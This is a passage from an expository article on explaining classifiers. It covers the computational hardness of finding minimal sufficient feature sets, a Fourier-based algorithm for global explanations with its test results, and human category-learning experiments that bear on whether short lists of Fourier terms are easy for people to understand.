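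Low degree guarantees small sufficient sets for labels, because it limits how many inputs a label can depend on, and those inputs are always sufficient. In a decision tree of depth d, the inputs tested on the path to a leaf form a sufficient set of size at most d. Real-valued outputs have no such guarantee, because they can depend on every input even at degree one.

### Why the smallest set is hard to find

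Checking that a set of features is sufficient requires showing that no combination of values for the remaining features would change the output. Finding the smallest such set also requires searching over sets. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* collects the known hardness results. For random forests and neural networks, deciding whether there is a sufficient set of at most k features is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. Problems in Σ₂ᵖ involve deciding whether some choice works against every possible response, and theorists believe that the hardest of them are harder than anything in NP. For random forests, SHAP values are therefore easy to compute when features are independent, while smallest sufficient sets are very hard to find.

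A probabilistic explanation is a set of features that, when fixed, keeps the output the same with, say, 95 per cent probability while the other features vary at random. Finding the smallest such set is NP-hard even for a single decision tree. For both trees and neural networks, it is also NP-hard to find a set within a factor of n^(1−α) of the smallest size, where n is the number of features and α is any positive number. With 1,000 features and α = 0.1, that factor is about 500. Searching only for small sets is also hard. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm has a running time that is exponential only in the size of the set, even for neural networks whose output never falls when a feature increases.

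A short Fourier list helps with only part of this problem. If f has outputs +1 and −1 and the other features are uniformly random, the probability that the output stays the same when we fix K is

(1 + f(x) · Σ over all T ⊆ K of F(T) · χ_T(x)) / 2

where F(T) are the coefficients of f over the features. One pass through the list therefore scores any set we propose, and a score of 1 means that the set is sufficient. We can start with all the features and drop them one at a time as long as the score stays at 1. This ends with a set from which nothing more can go, but not necessarily with the smallest one. Suppose the output is on if a patient has symptom 1 or all of symptoms 2, 3 and 4, and the patient has all four. If we drop symptom 1 first, we end with the other three, although symptom 1 alone would have been enough.

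### One set for all inputs

The search becomes easier if we want one set of features that works well on average over all inputs. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* defines the error of a set K as the probability that a classifier gives different labels to a random input and to a second random input that agrees with it on K. With labels +1 and −1 and independent features, the error is

(1 − Σ over all T ⊆ K of F(T)²) / 2

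where the F(T) now belong to a basis adapted to the distribution of the features. To see why, average the previous formula over all inputs x. By orthogonality, the product of f(x) and the inner sum averages to the sum of squared coefficients inside K. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the error.

For three uniformly random inputs, the errors are as follows.

| Features in K | AND or OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|
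| 0 | 0.219 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.188 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

Adding a feature to the set brings in every term whose other features are already there, so the gains grow as the set does. An XOR adds no gain until its last input is included, so it can't guide the earlier choices of a greedy method that adds the best single feature at each step.

The paper's algorithm instead searches for large Fourier coefficients and then compares sets of up to k features. With probability at least 1 − δ, it returns a set whose error is within ε of the lowest possible. The classifier doesn't have to be sparse or of low degree, because a term on more than k features can't lie inside a set of k features.

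The number of queries roughly quadruples with each binary feature added to the explanation; in tests, the factor was 4.2. If features have c possible values, the factor is about c². The number of queries grows because a set of k binary features has 2^k coefficients whose errors add up, so each coefficient has to be more accurate as k increases.

In tests on hidden parities, the algorithm found the best set in all 130 runs, while a greedy method found it in 7 of the 120 runs with parities of two or more inputs. Another test used a function that equals 1 when a distracting feature is present and equals a parity of other features when it is absent. The algorithm succeeded in all 40 runs, while the greedy method usually picked the distracting feature and then stopped.

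The spectral algorithm's advantage over the greedy method was smaller on real data. The researchers trained small neural networks on nine datasets with 8 to 20 binary features. The spectral algorithm found the exact best set in 246 of 270 runs and the greedy method in 211, but the greedy method's error was never more than 0.018 above the best. For five-feature explanations, the spectral algorithm took 4 to 41 minutes and the greedy method took a fraction of a second.

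The guarantee was weak in these tests. The experiments used ε = 0.35, and the error can't exceed 0.5, so the guarantee adds no information when the best error is above 0.15. This happened for four of the nine datasets with five-feature explanations. The algorithm also used only one per cent of the samples that the proof requires, but it still made about 35 billion queries to find five out of 20 features. Twenty binary features have only about a million combinations. Running the network once on each combination would have given the exact answer, and the researchers did this to check the results. The method is more useful when there are many features and k is small. It found three-way parities among 128 features in under four minutes, and listing every input is impossible with that many features.

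Another weakness is the assumption that features are independent. For a classifier trained on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, the best three features were whether a person is over 31, whether they have more than two prior offences, and whether they are under 25. If these features are treated as independent, some randomly generated people are both over 31 and under 25, and the classifier's labels for these impossible people count towards the error.

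Heidari and Khardon extended the search for large coefficients to dependent features, and their version needs only samples from the distribution. But the error formula relies on every term outside K averaging to zero once the features in K are fixed, which can fail when features depend on one another. Finding good global explanations for such data is still an open problem.

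## Is a short list of terms easy for people to understand?

An explanation has to make sense to a reader, even if it is exact and takes little compute. Psychologists have long studied the related question of how easily people learn to sort objects into two groups. When each feature of the objects has two possible values, the sorting rule is a Boolean function, so we can compute its spectrum and compare it with the number of mistakes people make.

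### Six ways to sort eight objects

Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins ran the best-known of these studies in 1961. Their objects differed in three two-valued features, such as shape (square or triangle), colour (black or white) and size (large or small), which makes eight combinations. Four objects belonged to group A and the other four to group B. There are 70 ways to choose four objects out of eight, but only six types remain if we ignore which feature is which and allow the two values of any feature to be swapped.

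The 1961 study had only six participants, so *Comparing models of rule-based classification learning* (Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues, 1994) repeated it with 120 students, using solid and dotted lines in place of colours. Each student learned two of the six types, so each type had 40 learners. Objects appeared on a screen one at a time, the student chose a group for each, and the computer showed whether the choice was right. Training stopped after four error-free passes through the eight objects, or after 400 trials.

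The table gives an example of each type and the average error rate over 400 trials, with any trials after a student stopped counted as correct.

| Type | Objects in group A | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| I | squares | 1.0% |
| II | black squares and white triangles | 3.2% |
| III | among large objects, the squares; among small ones, the black objects | 6.1% |
| IV | objects with at least two of the features square, black and large | 6.5% |
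| V | squares, except that the small white square and the small white triangle swap groups | 7.5% |
| VI | objects with an odd number of the features square, black and large | 14.3% |

A student made about four mistakes on Type I, 13 on Type II, between 24 and 30 on Types III to V, and 57 on Type VI. Types III, IV and V did not differ significantly from one another, but the other increases were significant. The order of difficulty was the same as in 1961. Students eventually learned the rule in all but six of 240 attempts, and four of those six failures were on Type VI.

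### The spectra of the six types

We code group A as +1 and group B as −1, and let χ₁, χ₂ and χ₃ be +1 for square, black and large objects respectively, and −1 otherwise. Because each group has four objects, the Fourier coefficient of a non-empty set is the average of its parity over the four members of group A. In Type III, for example, group A has three squares and one triangle, so the coefficient for shape is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 1/2. Group A also has two large and two small objects, so the coefficient for size is 0.

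| Type | Fourier expansion | Terms | Degree | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | χ₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| II | χ₁χ₂ | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| III | (χ₁ + χ₂ + χ₁χ₃ − χ₂χ₃)/2 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| IV | (χ₁ + χ₂ + χ₃ − χ₁χ₂χ₃)/2 | 4 | 3 | 1.5 |
| V | (χ₁ + χ₁χ₂ + χ₁χ₃ − χ₁χ₂χ₃)/2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| VI | χ₁χ₂χ₃ | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Type II is a two-way XOR, and Type VI is a three-way XOR. Type III has the same form as the small decision tree for the film review, where the answer about one word determined which word to check next. Type IV is the majority function.

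The number of terms doesn't predict how hard people find each type, because Type VI, the hardest, has as many terms as Type I, the easiest. Degree is a better predictor, but Types II and III have the same degree, as do Types IV, V and VI. Using the number of terms to break these ties makes the ordering worse, because it ranks Type VI as easier than Types IV and V.

The Möbius basis isn't much use for this comparison. With outputs 0 and 1, Type IV has four to seven Möbius terms, depending on which values we call 1, even though people are learning the same type of category.

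Shepard and colleagues explained the order of difficulty by attention. A Type II learner can ignore size, while Types III to VI depend on all three features. In Types III to V, sorting by one well-chosen feature gives the right answer three times out of four, but in Type VI no single feature or pair of features is better than guessing. Greedily grown decision trees have trouble with a lone XOR for the same reason.

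### When XOR stops being easy

The advantage of Type II over Types III to V depends heavily on the objects and the instructions. In *Abstraction versus Selective Attention in Classification Learning*, Kurtz (2005) trained 109 students on Type I, II or IV, using patterned squares whose features were less obvious than shape and size. In up to 72 training trials, accuracy was 95 per cent for Type I, 71 per cent for Type II and 72 per cent for Type IV. More learners reached a perfect block on Type II than on Type IV (44 against 26 per cent), but neither difference between these two types was significant.

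In a second experiment with five features, XOR learners were more likely to master the task than people learning a majority-type category, but made more errors while learning. When Kurtz left out the borderline objects, the majority-type category became easier than XOR.

*Complexity Measures and Concept Learning* (Pape, Kurtz and Sayama, 2014) describes a later review and series of experiments which found that Type II is no easier than Types III to V unless the instructions encourage people to look for rules or attend to particular features. It also collects results that fit a different order, I, IV, III, V, II, VI, in which Type II (XOR) is harder than Types III to V. This order appears in full when adults sort colours that differ in brightness, saturation and hue, which are hard to judge separately. The evidence from other learners supports only part of the order. Four rhesus monkeys found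 Type II harder than the average of Types III to V, and children aged three to eight found it the hardest of the four types they tried.

Average sensitivity, introduced earlier for transformers, nearly matches this second order. It ranks Type I first, then III and IV together, then II and V together, and Type VI last. A high value means that objects differing in only one feature often belong to different groups, which makes the groups harder to learn for learners who judge by overall similarity. Adults who can put a rule into words can avoid this difficulty.

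Smith, Jackson and colleagues gave people two XOR tasks that differed only in whether the content was easy to put into words. People learned suddenly, by discovering the rule, only in the verbal version. Kurtz's results also suggest that people can treat an XOR as a unit. After his students learned one, their ratings of how alike two objects looked correlated more strongly with a match on both relevant features together (0.62) than with a match on either alone (0.45 and 0.40). The correlation for a match on the irrelevant feature was about the same as for one relevant feature (0.42), so attention to each relevant feature separately doesn't explain the ratings. Kurtz concluded that learners recode the input, which is roughly what the Fourier basis does when it makes χ₁χ₂ a single term.

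Irrelevant features add no terms to a spectrum, but they can make a task much harder for people. When Snoddy and Kurtz added an irrelevant fourth feature, people still learned Type I quickly, but most made little progress on Type IV even after long training.

### Is the shortest formula the easiest?

Another way to measure an explanation's length is to count every mention of a feature in the shortest formula built from AND, OR and NOT. Feldman proposed in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000) that a concept's difficulty depends on this length. He found lengths of 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10 for Types I to VI, which matches the order of difficulty usually found in people.

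He then tested 41 types of category with three or four features, using drawings of "amoebas" whose nuclei differed in shape, size, shading and number. The 215 participants first saw all the examples and non-examples of an invented species on one screen. They had five seconds for each object in the smaller of the two groups, and then had to classify every object from memory. Accuracy fell as formulas got longer. People also did better when the smaller group was labeled "examples". Formula length and this labeling together explained half of the variance in accuracy.

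The labelling effect may explain the old finding that ANDs are easier to learn than ORs. An AND of two features picks out one of the four combinations, while an OR picks out three. Feldman therefore treats them as the same category with the labels exchanged. The Fourier spectra of AND and OR match closely, which supports this view.

However, Feldman had found his formulas by a heuristic, and some weren't the shortest. *A note on the complexity of Boolean concepts* (2006) found shorter ones and showed that the corrected lengths no longer match the order of how hard people find the types. Type III, for instance, needs only four mentions (large and square, or small and black), which ties it with Type II. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird, in *The acquisition of Boolean concepts* (2013), add that there is no good reason to exclude XOR. If we allow it, Type II needs two mentions and Type VI three, so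 Type VI, the hardest category, gets a shorter formula than Type III. Formula length thus has the same weakness as the number of terms, because it depends on which operations count as basic.

Feldman's second theory, from 2006, breaks a category down into simpler regularities and averages their complexity, with weights that depend on how many features each regularity involves. Feldman calls this a kind of "spectral breakdown" in the abstract of a talk, *Detecting simple patterns in featural data*, and it resembles sorting a spectrum by degree. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird propose a rival theory, which they favour, that people remember a category as a set of cases and drop any feature that makes no difference within a case. The more cases remain, the harder people should find the category.

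The table also includes a measure by Pape and colleagues, which adds up the uncertainty about the group, in bits, that remains when someone knows the values of zero, one, two or three features. One version assumes people look at the most informative features, and the other averages over all choices of features. The values in the last two columns follow from their formula.

| Type | Formula length, Feldman (2000) | Corrected length | Algebraic complexity, Feldman (2006) | Remembered cases | Uncertainty, best features | Uncertainty, average |
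|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| II | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| III | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2.31 | 2.37 |
| IV | 6 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| V | 6 | 6 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.31 | 2.60 |
| VI | 10 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Corrected formula length, algebraic complexity and the number of remembered cases all give Type II and Type III the same score. This is a smaller fault than it once seemed, because Type II is easier to learn than Type III only under some conditions. The two versions of the uncertainty measure together reproduce both orders of difficulty exactly, but the version for each group of learners has to be chosen beforehand.

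Six types are too few to choose between theories. Feldman's larger set of results has 76 categories, counting both ways of labelling. On this set, the number of remembered cases explains 57 per cent of the variance in difficulty, and algebraic complexity explains about 50 per cent. Each explains some variance that the other does not. Much of the variance in human difficulty still remains unexplained, even for categories with at most four features.

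### From learning a rule to reading one

Nobody in these experiments was asked to read an explanation of a model, so the results are only indirect evidence about lists of terms. Learners have to discover a rule from examples, whereas an explanation states it. Type VI is the hardest category to discover, but someone who is told that group A contains the objects with an odd number of the three features can apply the rule at once.

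Ordinary language can also be much shorter than any list of terms. In experiments that Goodwin and Johnson-Laird describe, people worked out how three switches controlled a light and then explained it in their own words. Only 2 per cent of the descriptions were shortest formulas. Many used ideas such as "the same position" or the number of switches turned to the right. One concept became easy because people noticed that the light came on when the switches were all on or all off. As a function with outputs 0 and 1, this has four Fourier terms and seven Möbius terms:

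(1 + χ₁χ₂ + χ₁χ₃ + χ₂χ₃)/4

1 − m₁ − m₂ − m₃ + m₁m₂ + m₁m₃ + m₂m₃

Both lists are exact, but a reader would have to do some work to see that they mean "all the same".

People also misread short descriptions. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird asked participants which objects fit the description "It's red and it's square, or else it's red", where "or else" means that exactly one of the two parts is true. The description fits only red objects that aren't square, because both parts are true of a red square. But most participants listed red squares and red objects in general. They did well on similar descriptions without this difficulty.

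The same function has two Möbius terms, +1 for "red" and −1 for "red and square". The second term corrects the first, and someone who reads it as another case in which the output is on would make the same mistake. The minus sign may help, but the experiment didn't test that. A follow-up experiment could present one function as a list of ANDs, a list of parities or a sentence, and ask people to predict its output for new masks.

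Such a test would be useful because explanation methods often use length to measure simplicity. For example, *Short Boolean Formulas as Explanations in Practice* (Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues, 2023) fixes a length k and selects the formula of that length with the smallest error. Shorter formulas take less time to read, but the category experiments show that two formulas of equal length can differ in difficulty.

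The lists that describe language models are also far longer than any in these experiments. Types III to V have four Fourier terms, all the same size, while the SPEX surrogates for film reviews had dozens or hundreds, each with its own weight. Kang and colleagues concede that going through them by hand is slow, so a reader will probably look only at the largest few. For an AND of several words, those may all be parts of the same effect.
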